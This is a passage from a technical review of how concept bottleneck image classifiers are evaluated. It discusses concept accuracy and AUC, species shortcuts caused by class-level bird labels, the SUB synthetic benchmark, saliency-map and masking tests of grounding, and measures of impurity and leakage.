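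Jeon and colleagues compared four models that need no human concept labels, on photographs of birds, other animals, cars and skin diseases. They measured how many of the concepts that counted most for a decision were present in the image. Their own model, trained to base each concept on the relevant part of the image, had the highest share on three of the four collections. Srivastava and colleagues' model, which takes its concept labels from an object detector, had the highest share on the cars. Oikarinen and colleagues' earlier model did not reliably base its decisions on concepts present in the image. The proportion of missing concepts therefore depends a good deal on how developers train the concept predictor.

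In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied models that switch most concepts off for each image, along with post-hoc models and Oikarinen and colleagues' design. They measured precision, the share of a model's active concepts that are labelled present. Unlike the existence score, precision counts every active concept equally, whatever its weight. They found that higher classification accuracy often came with lower precision, as models picked concepts that helped to separate the classes but were wrong for the image. They also combined precision, accuracy and the share of concepts switched off into a single measure. In a study with human participants, this measure matched people's trust in the models better than the standard metrics did.

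In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) built a post-hoc model whose concepts come from descriptions of the training images. They showed 39 volunteers a picture, the model's prediction and its top concepts. The volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the concepts described the image, and also whether the concepts were visible features with a causal link to the prediction. The new model got better ratings than a version whose concepts came from a language model that had never seen the images. But such ratings only compare one method with another, and even the examples that Gong and colleagues chose to publish contain odd concepts. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog without stripes, the first concept listed is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

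## What does a high concept accuracy show?

The usual measure of concept recovery is concept accuracy, the share of image–concept pairs for which the model's prediction, "present" or "absent", matches the label. On the bird photographs it is typically about 95%, and Koh and colleagues reported about 97%. They took this high accuracy as a sign that the model's concepts align with the true ones, but noted in a footnote that a model can also score well by learning spurious correlations that are present in the test images too. The class-level labels of the bird photographs create such a correlation.

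### Scoring a single concept

The model converts each concept score into a prediction of "present" or "absent" by applying a threshold, often 0.5. The accuracy for a concept is the share of images on which this prediction is right, and it depends heavily on how common the concept is. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show a hooked bill, a predictor that always outputs "absent" is right on the other 900. Its accuracy is 90%, although it never detects a hooked bill.

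Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of images with the concept that the predictor marks "present" and the share of images without it that the predictor marks "absent". A predictor that always answers "absent" scores 0% and 100%, which average to 50%.

| Predictor | Hooked bills found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "absent" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
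| Detects most bills | 80 | 90 | 89% | 85% |

Anyone choosing between these two by accuracy would pick the one that detects nothing.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image that shows the concept has a higher score than a randomly chosen image that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A constant score gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Because only the order of the scores matters, the AUC also suits models whose scores are ratings or lengths along a direction. But the AUC can be high even when the yes-or-no answers a person sees are poor. If a score is 0.3 whenever the concept is present and 0.1 whenever it is absent, the AUC is 100%, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model never reports the concept.

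Most of the 112 bird concepts are absent from most birds, so "absent" is usually correct. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested one model that seems to have learned little more than to give that answer. The model, which had a separately trained predictor for each concept, reached 79.4% concept accuracy on the real photographs. On synthetic birds that each had one new attribute, it detected that attribute in 0.4% of cases. These results suggest that always answering "absent" would score almost 80% on this dataset, and that about a fifth of the concepts are present on a typical bird, slightly fewer than the previous section's rough estimate of 25%.

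When the baseline accuracy is that high, large differences between models look small. Koh and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to find the concepts inside an ordinary network. These classifiers were about 91% accurate, compared with 97% for the concept bottleneck models. The gap is wider on the F1 score, at 0.77 compared with 0.92. F1 combines precision with the share of present concepts that a model finds, and it doesn't count correct absences.

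### What an average over concepts hides

Papers usually report one accuracy, averaged over all the concepts, but an explanation shows perhaps five of them. A model that gets 107 concepts right 99% of the time and the other five only 60% of the time still averages 97%, and those five could be the ones that decide the label.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of one bad concept in a task where a model sorts fictional robots into two types by their body parts. A simulated expert and a language model each corrected the sorting model's concepts. The expert was right 80% of the time on every concept. The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, but only at chance level on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language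 model's achieved only 11%. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees and left all the others alone, the improvements swapped too.

Average concept accuracy can also stay high while the model misidentifies many of the birds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The jointly trained model still had a concept accuracy of 93%, but it named the wrong species 48% of the time, compared with 20% on the original photographs. At 93%, an average of about eight of the 112 concepts are wrong on each picture, which is easily enough for the model to mistake one species for a similar one.

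Koh and colleagues warned that an average accuracy may hide differences between concepts. When they plotted each concept's accuracy separately, they found that their models predicted every concept accurately. For the original bird photographs, the labels themselves are therefore a bigger worry than a few failing concepts.

### Recognising the species instead of the concept

Class-level labels are the same for every image of a species, so a model can recognise the species by any cue and output the concepts that go with it. Saralajew and colleagues compare this to a lookup table. A model that always recognised the species would have a concept accuracy of 100%, even if it used no information about the bird's beak or wings.

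The shortcut works nearly as well for a model that often gets the species wrong. Suppose it is right on 73% of photographs, and otherwise picks a similar bird that shares 80% of the true bird's concept labels. Its concept accuracy is then

0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 80% = 94.6%

Saralajew and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of 94.9% for a concept embedding model and 94.8% for a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. Five of the six models that Alshami and colleagues tested reached 95% or 96%. Each of these models correctly identified between 70% and 77% of the birds.

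The 80% is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If confused species shared only 70% of their labels, the figure would be 91.9%, and at 90% it would be 97.3%. Even two species picked at random should agree on roughly 68% of the labels if each has a fifth of the concepts (0.2² + 0.8²), mostly because they lack the same concepts.

This arithmetic shows only that species recognition could produce the published accuracies. Saralajew and colleagues argue that it must play a part. They reason that the workers' judgements match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, so a model that reported what each photograph shows should score about the same, and anything well above that has to come from cues to the species. The limit is probably higher than 82%, because a good detector wouldn't repeat the workers' mistakes. But no detector can see a hidden part, so a model with a concept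 accuracy of about 95% is very likely inferring some of its concepts from other things in the picture.

Another of their tests supports this. They turned the concept embedding model's scores for each photograph into 112 yes-or-no answers, then found the species whose list of labels was closest. The answers differed from that list on an average of only 3.9 concepts, while a worker's judgements of a photograph differ from the list for the photographed species on about 20. The comparison slightly favours the model, which could match any of 200 lists, but its answers still resemble a species description far more than they resemble what a person reported seeing. The closest list belonged to the right species for 70.5% of the photographs.

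### The same models under image-level labels

If class-level labels reward species recognition, the obvious remedy is to use the workers' original labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested three models with each kind:

| Model | Class-level accuracy | Class-level AUC | Image-level accuracy | Image-level AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 94.9% | 90.2% | 79.8% | 66.6% |
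| Jointly trained concept bottleneck model | 94.8% | 89.4% | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| Model that scores concepts from small patches of the image | 90.4% | 83.2% | 74.8% | 70.2% |

The concept embedding model has an accuracy of 79.8% but an AUC of 66.6%, which is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. The accuracy is higher because most concepts are absent. The workers reported roughly 26 concepts in every 100 pairs, compared with 20 in the class-level labels, so always answering "absent" would be right about 74% of the time. The model beats that by only about six percentage points. In the image-level columns, the order of the three models by accuracy is the reverse of their order by AUC, so a researcher choosing by accuracy would pick the model that ranks the images worst.

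Labelling errors account for part of the fall, because no model can predict an individual worker's mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues also tested each model against the kind of labels it had not trained on. The concept embedding model trained on class-level labels matched 81.2% of the workers' judgements, slightly more than the version trained on those judgements. A lookup table given the correct species would match about 82%. Neither version therefore predicts what a worker saw in a particular photograph any better than the bird's species does.

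Conversely, the version trained on the workers' judgements matched 84.1% of the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues take these results as evidence that the two sets of labels are largely consistent. But always answering "absent" would score about 74% on one set and 80% on the other, which weakens that evidence.

### Birds with one attribute swapped

Bader and colleagues avoided the problem by making images of birds whose attributes they knew. Their benchmark, SUB, consists of 38,400 synthetic images of birds from 33 of the species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Recognising the blue jay no longer helps a model identify the crown colour, because the attributes listed for the species include the wrong colour.

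Such pictures are hard to make because an image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues had the generator produce two images at once from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the two wherever the images were similar, which gave the blue jay a yellow crown. They then gradually let the images separate and discarded the second one.

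The researchers made 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute, used a vision-language model to check for the attribute, and kept the 50 most convincing. People then inspected a sample, and the researchers dropped attributes and pairings that had often failed inspection. For the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts, the new labels were 98.9% accurate according to the inspectors' ratings. On the real photographs, the workers' judgements of the same 17 attributes agreed with the class-level labels only 57.5% of the time.

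The benchmark measures how often a model detects the new attribute and how often it leaves out the attribute that the new one replaced. The last column below averages these two scores, as balanced accuracy does.

| Model | Concept accuracy on real photographs | New attribute detected | Old attribute left out | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
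| Jointly trained | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Jointly trained on image-level labels | 86.0% | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| Separate predictor for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 50.2% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

(For people, the figure on real photographs is how often one worker's label agrees with the majority for the species.)

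Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model that has learned to answer "absent" most of the time will miss many new attributes but also correctly omit the old ones. Averaging the scores for detecting new attributes and omitting old ones is fairer, and the first two models still fall below 50%. The independently trained model reported the attribute that had been removed 48% of the time and its replacement only 41% of the time. We would expect this if the model recognised the species and listed its usual concepts, but not if it simply failed on synthetic images. In one example, a model shown the blue jay with the yellow crown gave precisely the concepts of an ordinary blue jay.

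Training on image-level labels did not help the jointly trained model detect new attributes. The model predicted fewer of the old attributes, but mostly because it predicted fewer attributes of both kinds.

Alshami and colleagues' results are similar. Their six models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases and left out the old one in 50% to 61%, and the average of the two rates was below 50% for every model. Their concept embedding model had higher concept accuracy on real photographs than Bader and colleagues' (96% against 81%), but on unfamiliar birds it left out the old attribute much less often (52% against 87%). This is only one suggestive comparison, since the two groups trained their models differently.

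A model for ordinary birdwatching can infer a bird's crown color from its species with little harm to its species predictions, because no real blue jay has a yellow crown. But readers use the concepts to check the prediction, and concepts inferred from the species cannot provide an independent check. Unusual cases also matter more in medicine, where a patient may have a disease without one of its typical signs. A stronger objection to the test than the birds' unrealistic coloring is that the models had never seen synthetic images, which may have caused some of their errors. Testing them on synthetic birds without any swap would show how many.

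Large vision-language models do somewhat better, though their results aren't directly comparable because they had to choose one attribute from a group, such as one crown colour. CLIP and similar models picked the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. The models picked the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time, two to three times the rate for guessing.

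### What else a concept score contains

A score can separate "present" from "absent" perfectly and still contain information about other concepts. None of the measures described so far would detect this. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with two versions of a set of five concept scores. In the clean version, each score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. The other version used the same ranges but divided each into 16 slices, and the slice depended on which of the other four concepts were present. With a threshold of 0.5, both versions are 100% accurate on every concept. In the second version, though, the fourth digit or so of the "white throat" score would be enough to work out the bill, the wings and the other remaining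 concepts.

To detect such extra information, the researchers train a small network for every pair of concepts i and j to predict the true value of concept j from the score for concept i. They put the resulting AUCs into a grid, π(scores), and build a second grid, π(labels), by predicting each concept from the true values of the others. Their oracle impurity score measures the distance between the two grids:

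impurity = (2 / k) × √( Σᵢⱼ [π(scores)ᵢⱼ − π(labels)ᵢⱼ]² )

where k is the number of concepts. It is 0 if each score predicts every concept exactly as well as the true label does, and it can't exceed 1. Comparing with the true labels matters because real concepts are correlated. A "white throat" score should predict white bellies to some extent, and the formula penalises it only for predicting them better or worse than a real white throat would.

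Suppose a model has only two concepts, throat and bill, and they are unrelated. Each true concept predicts itself perfectly (AUC 1) and the other at chance (0.5). Suppose the model's throat score predicts the throat with an AUC of 0.95 and the bill with 0.8, while its bill score predicts the bill with 0.9 and the throat with 0.5. These AUCs differ from those of the true concepts by −0.05, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The impurity is 0.32, nearly all of it because the throat score predicts the bill. In the demonstration with five concepts, the clean scores had an impurity of about 5% and the sliced ones about 23%.

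The measure also revealed a problem that concept accuracy had not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two identical models on pictures of simple shapes, but for one of them they gave 75% of the training pictures a background colour that matched the label. On clean test pictures, the two models recognised the concepts about equally well, but the one trained with coloured backgrounds predicted the labels poorly. Its concept scores had much higher impurity, probably because they also encoded the background.

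The same researchers proposed a niche impurity score to measure information spread over several concept scores. It measures how well a concept can be predicted from the scores that are not strongly correlated with it. A value of 0.5 should mean that no information has spread, and 1 that all of it has. Here the niche impurity was already 0.66 for the clean scores, at least partly because the concepts themselves were correlated, and only 0.72 for the sliced ones. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both measures to compare newer designs. But *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that, for the pairs of models it examined, the niche score tended to fall as leakage rose, when it should have risen.

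For each true concept, Alshami and colleagues' newer purity score is the best agreement between that concept and any concept score, minus the second-best. By this measure, models that pass on yes-or-no concepts are purer than those that pass on graded scores. However, the best match counts regardless of its name, so swapping the names of a model's "white throat" and "hooked bill" scores would not change its purity. Even a perfect detector would get a lower purity score for concepts that really do occur together, a problem that the oracle impurity score avoids.

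Purity scores cannot detect the species shortcut either. A model that always recognised the species and output its list of labels would produce the same grid as the labels, so its oracle impurity would be zero. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives a related example, in which neither impurity score detected a problem in models whose concept predictors used the wrong part of the image. The scores compare a model's outputs with labels, so they cannot show which part of the image an output was based on.

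### What a sound test of recovery needs

The concept labels have to describe the individual image. Several people should label each image, so that one person's mistake doesn't determine the label, and they need a "not visible" option, so that a model isn't expected to detect hidden legs.

Testing whether a concept score reflects more than the class label requires a concept that varies among images with the same label. One can then compute the concept's AUC within each species, comparing scores only between photographs of the same species that do and don't show the concept. A score that depends only on the species is the same for both photographs in every pair, so its AUC is exactly 50%. This test is impossible with class-level labels, because they give every photograph of a species the same concepts, but it could be run on the knee X-rays within each grade. Koh and colleagues' predicted findings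 for those X-rays had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the radiologists' findings. That figure pools knees of every grade, so some of it may reflect how diseased a knee looks overall.

Where a within-class test is impossible, researchers can at least report the concept accuracy of a lookup table that uses the model's own species predictions. On the bird photographs, this would probably be close to 95%, so detecting the concepts themselves could add very little accuracy. Researchers should report results for each concept alongside its base rate, and look most closely at the concepts that the label predictor relies on most.

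Even a model that passed all of these tests could lack grounding. To find out whether a "hooked bill" score responds to the bill, researchers have to cover the bill or trace which parts of the picture produce the score.

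## Does the concept predictor look at the right part of the image?

To test grounding, researchers either map the regions of the image that a concept score depends on or hide a body part and see whether the score falls. On the bird photographs, both kinds of test suggest that many concept scores depend heavily on something other than the named part. But the figures vary widely by method, and some are hard to distinguish from chance.

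### How the tests work

A map gives each pixel, or each cell of a coarse grid, a value for how much it contributes to one concept score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Grad-CAM instead takes the last grid of features inside the network, weights each feature by its effect on the score, and adds them up, which gives a smooth but blurry map. These methods are approximations, and they can produce different maps for the same score on the same image.

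In the other kind of test, researchers black out or blur the bill and compare the "hooked bill" score before and after. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example in which both tests agree. A standard concept bottleneck model gave a bird an 86.4% probability of having a grey forehead, while the map for that concept was brightest on the bird's underside. When they removed the whole head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

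Hiding part of an image may change a concept's score just because the edited image looks unlike the training data, as when a black disc covers a bird's head. A fair test therefore also hides an unrelated part and compares the two changes. An unchanged score does not prove that the model ignores the hidden part. If the model can recognise a white throat from either the throat itself or the shape of the head, hiding only one of them may leave the score high.

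### The early saliency maps

Researchers began to doubt grounding soon after concept bottleneck models appeared. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps, which show the pixels that matter most to a score, for jointly and independently trained bird models. In both, the map for wing pattern covered the entire bird. For leg colour, none of the three gradient-based methods they tried produced a map that picked out the leg. Both models had predicted the concept correctly on the photographs used, so detection errors can't explain the result.

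Margeloiu and colleagues published only a few pictures and suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* later found the same pattern for every training scheme it examined. The saliency maps did not highlight different regions for different concepts, and concepts with similar predictions tended to have similar maps. To measure how common the problem is, researchers needed a score they could compute over thousands of images.

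### Comparing maps with marked body parts

Such a score is possible because the bird dataset marks the location of body parts. Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of 12 parts, leaving out concepts such as overall size. They then checked whether the most active region of each concept's map contained the marked point for the matching part. Their location score is the share of a decision's top concepts that pass this check.

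Aysel and colleagues' maps suit post-hoc models well. In these models, the concept score is a weighted sum of features, each averaged over the network's last grid. Aysel and colleagues applied the same weights before averaging, which gives one value per cell. The average of these values is the concept score, up to a constant factor, so the map divides the score exactly among the cells. However, each cell can draw on a large area of the photograph, so a bright cell over the wing doesn't prove that the evidence came from the wing.

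The table shows how often the region contained the right point for the top concept, with three ways of choosing that concept:

| Region checked | Chance | Top concept by contribution | By concept score | By weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active twelfth of the image | 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 10.8% |
| Most active quarter | 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Most active half | 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% | 52.3% |

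These results are only a little better than chance, and even that small improvement may not come from finding the right part. The chance figures assume the region could fall anywhere in the image, but the marked points are all on the bird. If a bird filled half the image and the most active twelfth of the image fell at random within the bird, it would contain the right point about 17% of the time. A map that highlighted the bird but not the right part could therefore do as well as this model's maps did. In one example, the map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and in another, the map for "blue crown" was most active around the leg.

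The score may also be too harsh because, like the existence score, it can penalise a model for correctly using a concept's absence. For example, a black throat should be among the least active places on the map for "white throat".

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only images that contain the concept. They cropped each photograph to the bird, drew a 90 × 90 pixel box around the most active point on the map, and checked whether the marked part fell inside. Standard concept bottleneck models passed 11.7% to 26.2% of the time across eight image networks. If the images were the usual 224 pixels square, the box covered about 16% of the picture, so these results are again close to chance. The network with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest location score.

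Post-hoc models did better on some networks, scoring up to 46.4%, but scored as low as 10.7% on others. For every design, the three lowest scores came from transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Either transformers ground concepts less well or the mapping method, a variant of Grad-CAM, works less well on them. Huang and colleagues chose that method because it gave the older models their best results. Their own model scored 42.4% to 70.5%, but they used a different kind of map for it, so its lead may partly reflect the change of map.

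### How much depends on the mapping method

A test based on the single most active point ignores the rest of the map. Alshami and colleagues used the energy pointing score, which is the share of a map's positive values that fall inside the marked region:

energy pointing score = (positive values inside the region) / (all positive values)

With Grad-CAM, they describe scores of around 40% on the bird photographs, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part, another collection of photographs with labelled object parts. The averages for individual models were often lower on the birds. The next table gives the range across six models for three mapping methods:

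| Images | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

On the birds, the score depends more on the method than on the model. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the blurry Grad-CAM map by a detailed gradient map, which may raise the score for eyes and bills because they contain sharp edges, whether or not the model relies on them. The same models appear to take most of their evidence from the right part under Guided Grad-CAM but less than 30% of it under Input×Gradient.

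The methods don't agree on which models are best either. On the birds, a model with noise added to its concept scores ranked last of the six by Grad-CAM but tied for first by Input×Gradient. The two methods' rankings of all six models were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03). Alshami and colleagues conclude that grounding is weak whichever method one uses. That is reasonable for the two collections of object parts, but the scores on the birds are a poor basis for choosing between models.

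The scores should also be compared with the region's share of the image, which is what an evenly spread map would score. A score of 5% for a part that covers 2% of the image shows more concentration than a score of 40% for a part that covers 35%. Much of the drop from birds to Pascal-Part could therefore reflect smaller parts. Models can still locate small parts. One that Yan and colleagues trained on marked regions located 84% of the regions that covered less than 1% of the image, compared with 39% to 52% for three models trained without marked regions.

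### Using the head to recognise the wing

Saralajew and colleagues avoided mapping methods by testing a model that computes each concept score separately for every patch of 33 × 33 pixels and keeps the highest. Researchers can therefore see which patch produced the score. The model is trained with concept labels but not the locations of the parts, so it has to learn which patches best predict each label.

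The researchers measured how often the winning patch lay within about 34 pixels of the marked part, on images 224 pixels wide. They counted only cases where the part was visible, the annotator was fairly sure the concept was present, and the model agreed. A randomly placed patch would be that close about 7% of the time.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
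|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model located head concepts well but body, wing and tail concepts badly, because it mostly used the head to predict those too. This is the species shortcut again, since the head is often the easiest place to recognise a species.

Image-level labels weaken this shortcut, because two birds with the same face can have different wing labels. The ratio of head accuracy to body accuracy fell from 4.4 to 1.3, but accuracy for tails and legs stayed close to chance. In a stricter test, the researchers compared parts that share a description, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the winning patch was closer to the correct part. It was closer in 52% of cases with class-level labels and 57% with image-level labels, compared with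 50% for guessing.

These figures come from one unusual model. Standard concept predictors mix information from across the photograph, so the same test doesn't work on them. But they can use information from the head at least as easily, and doing so helps them fit class-level labels in the same way.

### Hiding the part and watching the score

Any model can be tested by hiding part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* blacked out the area around a body part and measured the average change in the concept scores. For a standard concept bottleneck model on the bird photographs, hiding the part that a concept names changed its score by 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part changed it almost as much, by 0.107. The paper's text gives the gap as 4.7%, but the two changes in its results table differ by only 0.006. The changes were 0.053 and 0.052 for Oikarinen and colleagues'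 design, and 0.035 and 0.034 for a concept embedding model. In one picture, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the tail was hidden, which the researchers attributed to the model inferring the colour from the body or head.

The closeness of these two changes matters more than their small size, because the measure averages over all 112 concepts and about 80% of them are absent from a typical bird. Hiding a brown wing should hardly affect a "blue wing" score that is already near zero. Even if a model's score for every present concept fell from 1 to 0, the average change would be only about 0.2. Hiding the named part should still change a grounded model's scores much more than hiding an unrelated part, and it did not for these models. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the two changes did differ for the standard model, at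 0.144 and 0.095.

Saralajew and colleagues tested only concepts that were labelled present, so absent ones did not dilute their averages. They blurred the named part and compared the fall in the score with the effect of blurring an unrelated part or a random area. The figures for those two controls below follow from the differences they report:

| Result of blurring | Local-patch model (scores from −1 to 1) | Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) |
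|---|---|---|
| Fall in score, named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall in score, unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Fall in score, random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Species prediction changes, named part | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The local-patch model's scores depend on what is in the image, but often on the wrong part of it. Blurring an unrelated part changed the scores nearly two thirds as much as blurring the part named in the concept. The score fell by 0.755 for head concepts but by only 0.135 for the rest, as expected if the model was using the head to score concepts about other parts.

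After the blur, the concept embedding model's concept scores hardly changed, but its species prediction changed in almost a fifth of cases. Its label predictor also uses the concepts' vectors, which can change when the scores don't. A person who compared only the scores before and after the blur couldn't tell why the predicted species changed.

The contrast is weaker than it looks for two reasons. A probability close to 1 can barely change despite a real loss of evidence, since a fall in the log-odds from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.993. The researchers also report changed species predictions only for blurs of the named part, so we don't know how many of those changes a blur anywhere in the image would have caused. Neither point explains why the score reacts almost equally to blurring the right part and the wrong one.

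Concept scores in other models also depend little on the image region that the concept describes. Jeon and colleagues deleted that region and, according to Saralajew and colleagues, found that models built without human concept labels kept 87% to 90% of the concept's score.

### When the labels make the right region worth using

Concept predictors can learn to use the right region. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained standard models on pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the label was the type of poker hand. Every concept label was accurate, and every card in a hand was visible.

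When the researchers dealt the cards at random, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive evidence on the correct card, compared with a third if the evidence were spread evenly. The result was about the same when they chose the cards so that each type of hand was equally common. They then made a version with class-level labels, in which each type of hand always had the same three cards. The model still identified the cards with 99.99% accuracy, but for most concepts the map no longer picked out the correct card.

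The two and four of hearts show why. In the class-level version, they appeared only in the straight flush, and therefore always together, so the model could not learn from the training data which of the two cards was the "two of hearts". The four of clubs appeared in two hands with different cards, and the map for that concept fell on the right card. The bird data has the same ambiguity because each species has a fixed list of concepts, though most pairs of concepts will differ in at least one of the 200 species.

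Playing cards are much easier than birds, because they are flat and their symbols always look the same. But the comparison keeps the task and the type of model fixed, so it is good evidence that labels matter. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* supports this with an experiment on pictures of triangles and squares whose shapes were independent of one another. Hiding the shape that a concept named changed a standard model's score by 0.50, compared with only 0.05 for hiding another shape.

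The concept embedding model failed even here, with changes of 0.38 and 0.36, although it recognised every shape in the intact pictures. Independent concepts may therefore be enough to ground a standard model, but not every design. The standard model was also less robust than the masking test suggests. The researchers could push its concept scores from one extreme to the other by searching for the most damaging change to the rest of the picture. This is a severe test because such carefully chosen changes can fool most image networks. Deeper networks were easier to fool, even with the number of parameters held constant.

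### Can evidence from elsewhere be legitimate?

People use context too. Someone who knows ducks knows the colour of a mallard's legs even when it is swimming. Class-level labels require such guesses because they apply whether or not a part is visible. A predictor that infers a hidden part from the rest of the image may therefore be doing what it was trained to do, and it will often be right.

This defence works better for hidden parts than for visible ones. Saralajew and colleagues' localisation test used only photographs in which the part was visible, and the class-level model still took most of its evidence for wings and bodies from the head. Some concepts, such as overall size and shape, belong to the whole bird rather than a small region, so the localisation tests leave them out. Saralajew and colleagues argue that the evidence for a concept should match what a user expects, and that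 very small patches miss shapes and patterns that people would want the model to use.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* argues that even accurate guesses from context break the separation between concepts and labels that the explanation depends on. Suppose a model's explanation for "mallard" lists orange legs, but the model inferred them from the green head. The evidence is the head, and the explanation presents an inference as an observation. A reader who sees both "green head" and "orange legs" on the list will count two pieces of evidence when the model used only one, and if the model gets the head wrong, both concepts will be wrong.

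Context can improve a prediction, so the reply doesn't show that a model should never use it. But a concept score of 0.9 looks the same whether the model detected the legs or inferred them from context. An interface that marked the legs as "not visible, inferred" would answer much of the objection, but it would need a model that can distinguish the two cases. Furby and colleagues describe the risk of missing this distinction in a hospital, where a radiologist who reads "fracture" may assume that the model used the same features of the X-ray as a person would, and so may overlook something.

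## How can a model classify well when its concept scores carry other information?

A concept score can correctly predict its own concept and still contain other information, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' sliced scores showed. The label predictor can use that information if it helps to identify the label.

### One concept, two shades of "present"

Suppose a model has to separate two species that both have white throats. It gives every photograph of species A a throat score of 0.95 and every photograph of species B a score of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, its concept accuracy is 100%. The throat score identifies the species every time, even though having a white throat doesn't distinguish them. This is called leakage, because the score contains information about the label that the true concept value does not. Saralajew and colleagues credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi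 and colleagues (2022) with the idea that graded scores can hold such information.

Joint training rewards this kind of shading because it can lower the label loss by more than it raises the weighted concept loss. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, lowering a correct score from 0.95 to 0.75 raises the concept loss by about 0.24. Koh and colleagues multiplied the concept loss by 0.01 in their bird model, which would shrink that increase to about 0.0024. If the lower score lets the model identify the species with certainty instead of guessing evenly between two, the label loss falls by about 0.69.

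Shading can also arise when the concept predictor is trained only on concepts, with no label loss. If species B has a slightly greyer throat, the predictor may give B lower scores for the throat concept. A label predictor trained on those scores can then use the lower values as evidence for B.

### Measuring the extra information

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes two information-theoretic measures of leakage. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image. It is one bit for two equally common species and two bits for four. The mutual information I(a; y) is the number of bits by which knowing the value of a reduces that uncertainty.

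Concept-to-label leakage, which the paper calls concepts-task leakage, compares a concept's score ĉᵢ with its true value cᵢ:

concept-to-label leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the example, H(y) is one bit. The concept's true value is the same for every bird, so I(cᵢ; y) is 0. The score determines the species, so I(ĉᵢ; y) is one bit. The leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. If a score is less informative about the label than the true concept is, the measure is 0, because the problem is then poor detection, not leakage.

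Inter-concept leakage applies the same comparison to a pair of concepts:

inter-concept leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ)))

Suppose four equally common species cover every combination of white throat and hooked bill. The bill score is 0 or 1. The throat score is 0.95 or 0.75 for the two white-throated species and 0.25 or 0.05 for the others, and the hooked-bill species has the higher score in each pair. The true concepts are unrelated, but the throat score also encodes bill shape, which gives an inter-concept leakage of 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71. The throat's concept-to-label leakage is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The extra bit of information about the bill raises both measures because bill shape helps identify the species.

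Researchers usually average these leakage values over all concepts, which can hide high leakage in a single concept. With a leakage of 0.5 in one of 112 concepts and none in the rest, the average is only 0.004, even if the label predictor relies on that concept more than on any other. The paper allows for a weighted average when some concepts matter more.

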